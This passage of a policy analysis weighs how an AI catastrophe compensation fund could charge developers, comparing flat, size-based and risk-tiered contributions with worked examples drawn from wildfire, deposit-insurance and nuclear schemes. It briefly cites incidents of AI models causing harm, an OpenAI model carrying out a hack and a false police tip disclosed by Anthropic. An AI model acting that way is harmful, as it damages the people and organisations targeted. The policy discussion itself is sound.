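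Sometimes the shared weakness will lie outside the developers' own systems. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, and many agents use the same software to connect to other programs. If one of these failed, developers could face many claims at once for a fault they could not have prevented. The CPUC makes a similar complaint about wildfires and suggests that insurers, local governments and publicly owned utilities could also pay into California's fund. An AI fund could likewise ask cloud companies to contribute, although each new kind of member would need its own measure of risk or size.

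### Members that can move

An AI fund would have to recalculate its members' shares often. California's wildfire fund could fix its shares for ten years partly because its three member utilities cannot move their power lines and were almost certain to be serving the same places at the end of that time. Business spending on frontier AI, by contrast, grew by more than 300% in 2025, and a developer that was negligible when an AI fund began could be one of its largest members two years later.

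Mergers create a problem for equal contributions. In the $900 million example, Alder, Birch and Cedar each pay $300 million. If Birch buys Cedar, the two remaining members each pay $450 million. The merged company saves $150 million a year without becoming any safer, and Alder pays the difference. Size-based and risk-based contributions avoid this because they charge the merged company for the combined revenue or risk of both companies.

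Foreign developers are harder to deal with. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court can order the local company to pay, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An American fund would face the reverse situation when a foreign model harmed people in the United States. It would also have to decide whether to pay foreigners whom its own members had harmed, whereas nearly everyone with a claim on the wildfire fund owned something in California.

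The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover any developer, wherever based, whose model harmed a state's residents or was accessible from the state. A court could apply this to a foreign company, but collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no American assets. A government could instead require developers to join the fund before selling AI services in its market. This should work for companies with paying customers, but it would do little about foreign developers that give their models away, and some of the danger may come from them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in October of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models.

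Unlike power utilities, AI developers can move abroad, so even compulsory membership may not prevent adverse selection. A charge that ignores risk would tempt the safest developers to leave, while a risk-based charge would tempt the most dangerous ones. If the most dangerous developers left, the public would still bear the worst risks but would have no fund to cover them. Under either charge, a national fund can charge developers only about as much as access to the country's market is worth to them.

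### Who would inspect the developers

The wildfire fund can ignore conduct when setting contributions because other institutions monitor it. Besides meeting the conditions for a safety certificate, utilities must follow CPUC rules for building and maintaining lines, and outside evaluators assess each company's safety culture. An AI fund that copied the contributions without these institutions would leave out the part of the system that does most to prevent fires.

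No American agency has comparable powers over AI developers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangerous abilities, but it is not a regulator. New York's new office will oversee safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) would have required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee in May.

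Senators have discussed a stronger measure, a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, so it might remove New York's office before a federal agency was ready to replace it. The White House has so far acted case by case. After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the administration ordered frontier developers to report similar incidents immediately and help the organisations affected.

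The lack of a strong regulator makes risk-based charges both more useful and harder to set. More of the incentive for developers to be careful has to come from the size of the charge. But the fund can't calculate that charge until someone has inspected the developers, and a regulator would be the natural choice. Unlike private assessors, a government could give the fund summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with weapons or hacking. If no agency takes on the job, the fund will need its own inspectors and the legal power to send them in.

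### What does carry over

An AI fund, like California's wildfire fund, would have so few members that one catastrophe could exhaust it, as the Eaton fire threatened to do in California. The safest member has as much reason as any other to ask what protection it would have once the money ran out.

Political pressure after a disaster would probably be similar too. In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Kahn cites a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately begun planning for the backlash after a catastrophe, which they expect to be a cyberattack.

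Insurers may react as quickly as politicians. Trout and colleagues put the economic cost of the attacks of September 11, 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money. Deaths and property damage account for only $56 billion of that, and much of the rest came from public fear. Insurers began to exclude terrorism, and major building projects stopped because lenders required cover that property developers could no longer buy. If an AI catastrophe had the same effect, a fund might become the only source of cover just after it had spent its money.

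The fund's members would then have to refill it while legislators were looking for someone to blame. California changed its utilities' shares eight months after the Eaton fire and gave no public reason. If an AI fund had not set its refilling rules in advance, it could easily end up charging the most to the developer that had failed most recently, even if another had since become more dangerous.

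## Designs that combine a size-based charge with a risk adjustment

A fund can charge by both size and risk by multiplying one by the other. The European Union's *Directive 2014/49/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires this of the schemes that protect bank depositors, so each bank's contribution depends on how much money the scheme insures there and how risky the bank is. American deposit insurance works similarly. A fund can also have developers pay part of each loss they cause, and collect money both before and after a catastrophe.

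| Part | What it adds | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-based charge | Steady income, from a figure auditors can check | Careful developers subsidise careless ones | A developer that gives its models away pays almost nothing |
| Risk tiers with a floor and a ceiling | A lower bill for safer developers | Inspections, and disputes over the results | Inspectors choose the wrong tier |
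| Retention | A reason to take care that needs no estimate of risk | Less protection for the developer | The developer cannot pay it, or passes it on to somebody else |
| Repayment after a finding of fault | A penalty for carelessness that nobody had to predict | A long investigation | The developer has no money left, or hides the evidence |
| Retrospective assessments | Money for a large loss without decades of saving | Uncertainty for every member | Members go bankrupt or leave just when the fund needs them |

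A flaw of multiplying size by risk is that a developer with little or no revenue would pay little or nothing, even in the highest tier. The European directive lets countries charge every bank a minimum contribution, however small its insured deposits. An AI fund could do the same for every developer whose models pass a set level of capability.

### What a retention adds

In the three-developer example, C can spend $150 million a year on a safeguard that halves its 2% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe. If the fund pays for the whole catastrophe, it has to credit C with more than three-quarters of the reduction in expected losses for the safeguard to save C money.

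Suppose instead that C pays the first $5 billion and the fund pays the other $15 billion. The safeguard then saves C $50 million a year directly, because it removes a 1% chance of paying $5 billion. C needs another $100 million from a lower contribution. The safeguard reduces the fund's own expected payments by $150 million, so the score has to credit only two-thirds of that reduction. In general, if the safeguard costs *K* and lowers the yearly chance of a loss *L* by *d*, and the retention is *R*, the score has to credit at least

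(*K* − *d* × *R*) ÷ (*d* × (*L* − *R*)).

With a retention of $8 billion, which is everything C owns, the required share falls to 58%, but any catastrophe would bankrupt C.

The improvement from three-quarters to two-thirds is modest, but it does not depend on inspectors. C must, however, have the $5 billion when it has to pay. A fund could require C to keep the money in a trust or buy insurance for the payment, though insurance would weaken the incentive unless the premium reflected C's precautions. C must also bear the cost itself, not pass it on to customers as PG&E does.

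A retention could also slow payments to victims. Trout and colleagues explain that a company with a self-insured retention typically manages the claims within it, including the legal defence. Victims might therefore have to settle with C before the fund paid them. The fund could avoid this by paying them immediately and collecting the $5 billion from C, but it would bear the loss if C could not pay.

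### The same total under four formulas

The fund's expected annual payments for catastrophes above the retention are $75 million for A, $75 million for B and $300 million for C, or $450 million in total. Suppose A accounts for 50% of the industry's size, B for 30% and C for 20%. The tiered formula multiplies these shares by 0.5 for a low-risk developer, 1 for a medium-risk one and 2 for a high-risk one. A and B are in the low tier and C is in the high one, so their weights are 25, 15 and 40. The fund then divides the $450 million cost among them in those proportions.

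| | Equal | Size-based | Fully risk-based | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150m | $225m | $75m | $141m |
| B | $150m | $135m | $75m | $84m |
| C | $150m | $90m | $300m | $225m |
| Total | $450m | $450m | $450m | $450m |

If C buys the safeguard, the fund's expected payments fall to $300 million a year and C moves to the middle tier.

| | Equal | Size-based | Fully risk-based | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
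| C's contribution with the safeguard | $100m | $60m | $150m | $100m |
| C's saving on its contribution | $50m | $30m | $150m | $125m |
| C's saving including the retention | $100m | $80m | $200m | $175m |

C buys the $150 million safeguard under the fully risk-based and tiered formulas but not under the other two. The tiered formula doesn't require an exact estimate of C's risk, because inspectors only have to put C in the right one of three groups. They should judge how dangerous a developer is for its size, because the basic charge already depends on size. For example, they can check whether the developer's filters cover every user.

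The tiers don't remove the subsidy. A pays nearly twice its expected loss, and C pays three-quarters of its own. Relative to its size, C is ten times as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, but its multiplier is only four times as high. A widely used model requires a larger reserve, which may justify part of A's extra charge.

The floor of 0.5 makes even the safest developer contribute something towards dangers that inspectors have missed. The ceiling of 2 limits how much a wrong score can add to a developer's bill, but it also leaves inspectors little room for error. If they choose the right tier 90% of the time, whether or not C has the safeguard, C's expected saving on its contribution falls from $125 million to $100 million. Adding C's saving on the retention brings the total to $150 million, so C only breaks even. Raising the top multiplier to 3 would make the safeguard worthwhile even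 if inspectors were right only 80% of the time. But if the fund still collected $450 million, wrongly moving A to the top tier would then add $188 million to its bill, compared with $150 million under the lower ceiling.

These savings again depend on the fund collecting less when its members become safer. If the fund kept collecting $450 million, C would save only $125 million, including the retention.

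A mutual could vary the cover it offers each developer instead of the price. Friedman suggests giving basic cover to developers that meet minimum safety standards and more cover to those that adopt additional practices. That would work for an arrangement that protects developers, but in a compensation fund it would leave the victims of the most dangerous developer with the least money. A fund could still use the idea by paying all victims in full and recovering more from developers that had earned only basic cover.

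### Collecting after a catastrophe

Repayment can reward precautions that inspectors overlooked. After paying its $5 billion retention, C has $3 billion left. Suppose investigators would always find C at fault if it had skipped the safeguard and never if it had bought it. Suppose also that a finding of fault would cost C the remaining $3 billion. Buying the safeguard would then save C another $60 million a year, on top of the $50 million from the retention. C would need only $40 million more, from a lower contribution, to cover the safeguard's cost, so the score would have to reflect just 27% of the reduction in the fund's risk.

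This depends on investigators judging fault correctly. If they blamed C half the time regardless of what it had done, the threat of repayment would add only $15 million a year to the value of the safeguard. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that letting an insurer recover money from the party at fault makes no-fault compensation fairer but slower and more expensive, because somebody has to establish what caused the harm. Haykel discusses paying victims first, which spares them the delay, but the fund still has to pay to establish the cause.

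Like liability, the threat of repayment also gives developers a reason to hide evidence. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report on the causes before settling a major claim. A compensation fund should not make victims wait for such a report, but it could reserve a cap on repayment, like the one California gives its utilities, for developers that kept full logs and opened them to investigators.

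Even with repayment, the fund would need far more money than C has. If C caused a catastrophe after the fund had collected $450 million a year for five years, the fund would have $2.25 billion, ignoring interest, and need another $12.75 billion. If the three developers split that by size, A would owe about $6.4 billion, B $3.8 billion and C $2.6 billion. If A owned $8 billion, it would lose four-fifths of it because of a rival's catastrophe. C could not pay both its assessment and a $3 billion repayment, so the fund should not count on receiving both.

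These bills would be more manageable in annual instalments, which is how nuclear operators would pay their retrospective premiums, according to the American Nuclear Society. Over ten years, A would pay about $640 million a year. Victims could not wait that long, so a government or a bank would have to lend the fund the money. The fund would also need a rule for deciding whom to pay first. After a nuclear accident, a federal court has to approve a plan for this before payments can exceed 15% of the available money, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

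The bank failures of 2023 show that a retrospective assessment can raise a sum of this size. The FDIC estimated as of September 2025 that it had to recover about $16.7 billion from banks, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025). But the FDIC could charge many large banks, and it already had a fund to pay depositors. An AI fund would have to collect from a few companies whose customers might be abandoning AI because of the same catastrophe.

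### Setting tiers and hearing appeals

The principles for running a fund that Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite include avoiding conflicts of interest and involving the industry where its expertise helps. These two are hard to reconcile in AI because most experts work for developers. One solution would be to let developers comment on the criteria for each tier but not vote on individual scores. A public body could employ the inspectors, and a separate panel could hear appeals.

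Similarly, a bank that disagrees with the risk assignment the FDIC gives it can ask officials to review it and then appeal to the Assessment Appeals Committee, according to LegalFix's *Section 327.4*, a 2019 copy of the rules. The results depend heavily on whether the officials have any discretion.

The FDIC sometimes adjusts a large bank's risk score at the bank's request. FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* lists 14 requests from 2018 to 2025. The FDIC granted six, partly granted one and refused seven. One successful bank held an unusual number of government-backed mortgages, to which the standard formula applied unrealistically high loss rates. The FDIC halved another bank's ten-point surcharge after the bank improved how it managed loans to start-ups. It turned down a bank that thought the formula overstated its risk from growth and concentrated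 lending. That bank had grown by 505% in three years, and the formula already ignored any growth above 80%.

The FDIC adjusts a bank's score only by five points or more, which discourages trivial disputes. Under its current pricing formula, reducing a score from 60 to 55 would save a bank with $100 billion of liabilities about $19 million a year.

Small banks, by contrast, failed in all five requests in the FDIC's *Small Bank Requests for Review of Assessment Rate*, which covers 2018 to early 2025, and in all three appeals. Two banks complained that buying a branch had made them look as if they were growing dangerously fast. The formula corrects for buying a whole bank but not for buying a branch. The FDIC told both banks that it had followed the rules. It told another bank that exceptions for individual banks would lead to inconsistent and unfair treatment.

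An AI fund would probably need the discretion that the FDIC has for large banks, because its few members would differ in ways no formula could anticipate. But the other members would have to pay for any discount given to one of them. If C persuaded the panel to move it to the middle tier without buying the safeguard, and the fund still needed $450 million, A would pay about $47 million more and B $28 million more. A and B should be able to contest C's appeal, even if they can't see all of its evidence.

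Secrecy has caused problems for Europe's Single Resolution Fund, which euro-area banks pay into so that regulators can deal with failing banks. According to a judgment published by BAILII, some institutions pay a flat rate and the others pay a contribution adjusted for risk. The adjustment compares banks with one another, so a bank cannot check how much it owes without information about its competitors.

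In 2020 the EU's General Court ruled that a bank must be able to calculate and verify its own contribution, according to Finance Finland, an industry group. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2021 and upheld the charging rules. But it annulled one German bank's bill because the fund's managers had withheld information they could have given without revealing business secrets, as Bion reports in *Court confirms legality of EU rules on calculation of ex ante contributions*. In December 2023 the General Court annulled the 2021 bills of six French banks and a German one, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board’s decision concerning 2021 contributions*.

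An AI fund could avoid some of this litigation by publishing fixed criteria for each tier, along with every member's tier and size. Each developer could then recalculate its bill without seeing its rivals' test results. Developers close to a boundary between tiers would still complain. The General Court considered that objection in a judgment available from Lexploria. It acknowledged that a bank could fall into a higher-risk group than a nearly identical bank, and into the same group as banks with much worse figures, but held that this did not by itself make the method unlawful.

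### New models and new developers

The fund would have to revise its scores often, because a new model can make an old assessment worthless. Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, when much of it is out of date. Annual scoring would also cause delays. If C installed its safeguard the day after an assessment, it would wait a year for its $125 million saving. The fund could reassess developers whenever they release a major model, suffer a serious incident or install an important safeguard. Constant reassessment would be expensive and make bills harder to predict, so quarterly billing with extra inspections after major changes may be a reasonable compromise.

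New developers have no record to assess. The FDIC's usual method of assessing small banks applies only to those it has insured for at least five years, according to S&P Global. Five years is far too long to wait in AI, but inspectors could test a newcomer's models and safeguards before release.

Until those tests are complete, the fund could charge a newcomer the top rate and refund the difference if it does well on them. Suppose a fourth developer, D, accounts for 2% of the industry's size and the fund still needs $450 million. D would pay about $22 million a year in the top tier and $11 million in the middle one. This arrangement gives D a reason to cooperate with inspectors without shutting it out of the market.

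The retention would be a bigger obstacle. If D owned $1 billion, it could not promise to pay the first $5 billion of a loss. The fund could lower D's retention to $1 billion and charge more for the extra cover, but D would still have less to lose than its larger rivals.

### Whether to start with a simple formula

A new fund could begin with a size-based charge and add risk tiers later. This would let it start collecting money sooner and give inspectors time to practise before their scores affected anyone's bill. But the fund might delay the tiers while waiting for data that never came. Insurers often enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as they learn from claims, but Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for frontier AI, because the technology changes faster than loss records accumulate. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because loss data would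 become available only if they happened.

The fund can accumulate inspection scores for developers even if few losses occur. In its first year, it could charge by size, impose a retention, and have inspectors score every developer without yet using the scores. It could then introduce tiers on a date fixed in advance, whether or not a catastrophe had occurred.

Starting with narrow multipliers might have little effect on safety. With multipliers of 0.8, 1 and 1.25, the safeguard would save C about $105 million a year, including the retention, so C would not buy it for the savings alone. C might still buy it if the law already provided for wider multipliers later.

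The fund could also start with discounts for steps that are easy to verify. The FDIC has proposed such a discount for large banks that are easier to wind up. According to Compliance Alliance, a bank would save half a cent per $100 for passing a test of the online data room that potential buyers would use, and another half a cent for providing temporary access to certain service providers and internal systems. An AI fund could give a developer a discount for proving that its filters covered every user or that outsiders could search its logs.

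The main argument against starting with a simple formula is that it may never change, as California's 2019 shares for its original fund have not. American law on nuclear power does better in one respect, because it requires the retrospective premium to be adjusted for inflation every five years. The 2023 adjustment raised the maximum premium by almost 25%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). But the adjustment changes only the amount, and the charge is still the same for every reactor.

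Size thresholds go out of date too. The FDIC has proposed raising the threshold between small and large banks from $10 billion of assets to $30 billion, which would reclassify 76 banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). It would then adjust the threshold for inflation every four years. An AI fund with a threshold based on computing power would need to revise it much more often and could not use inflation to set the new level.

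Developers that benefit from the size-based charge will defend it. C pays $90 million a year under that charge and would pay $225 million under the risk tiers, so each year of delay would save C $135 million. A and B would together save the same amount from the change, so C might not succeed in blocking it. But if the largest developer were also the riskiest, it would have the most to lose from risk tiers and the most money to spend on lobbying.

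Legislators could discourage delay by writing a default into the original law that raises the total the fund collects until it has scored all its members. For example, the law could double every contribution during that period and credit the excess against later bills. Putting every developer in the top tier would not work by itself, because if they all had the same multiplier and the fund collected the same total, each would pay exactly what it had paid under the size-based charge. With doubled contributions, even C would have a reason to want the scoring finished, because it would pay $180 million a year until then and could afterward reduce its bill to $100 million by buying the safeguard.
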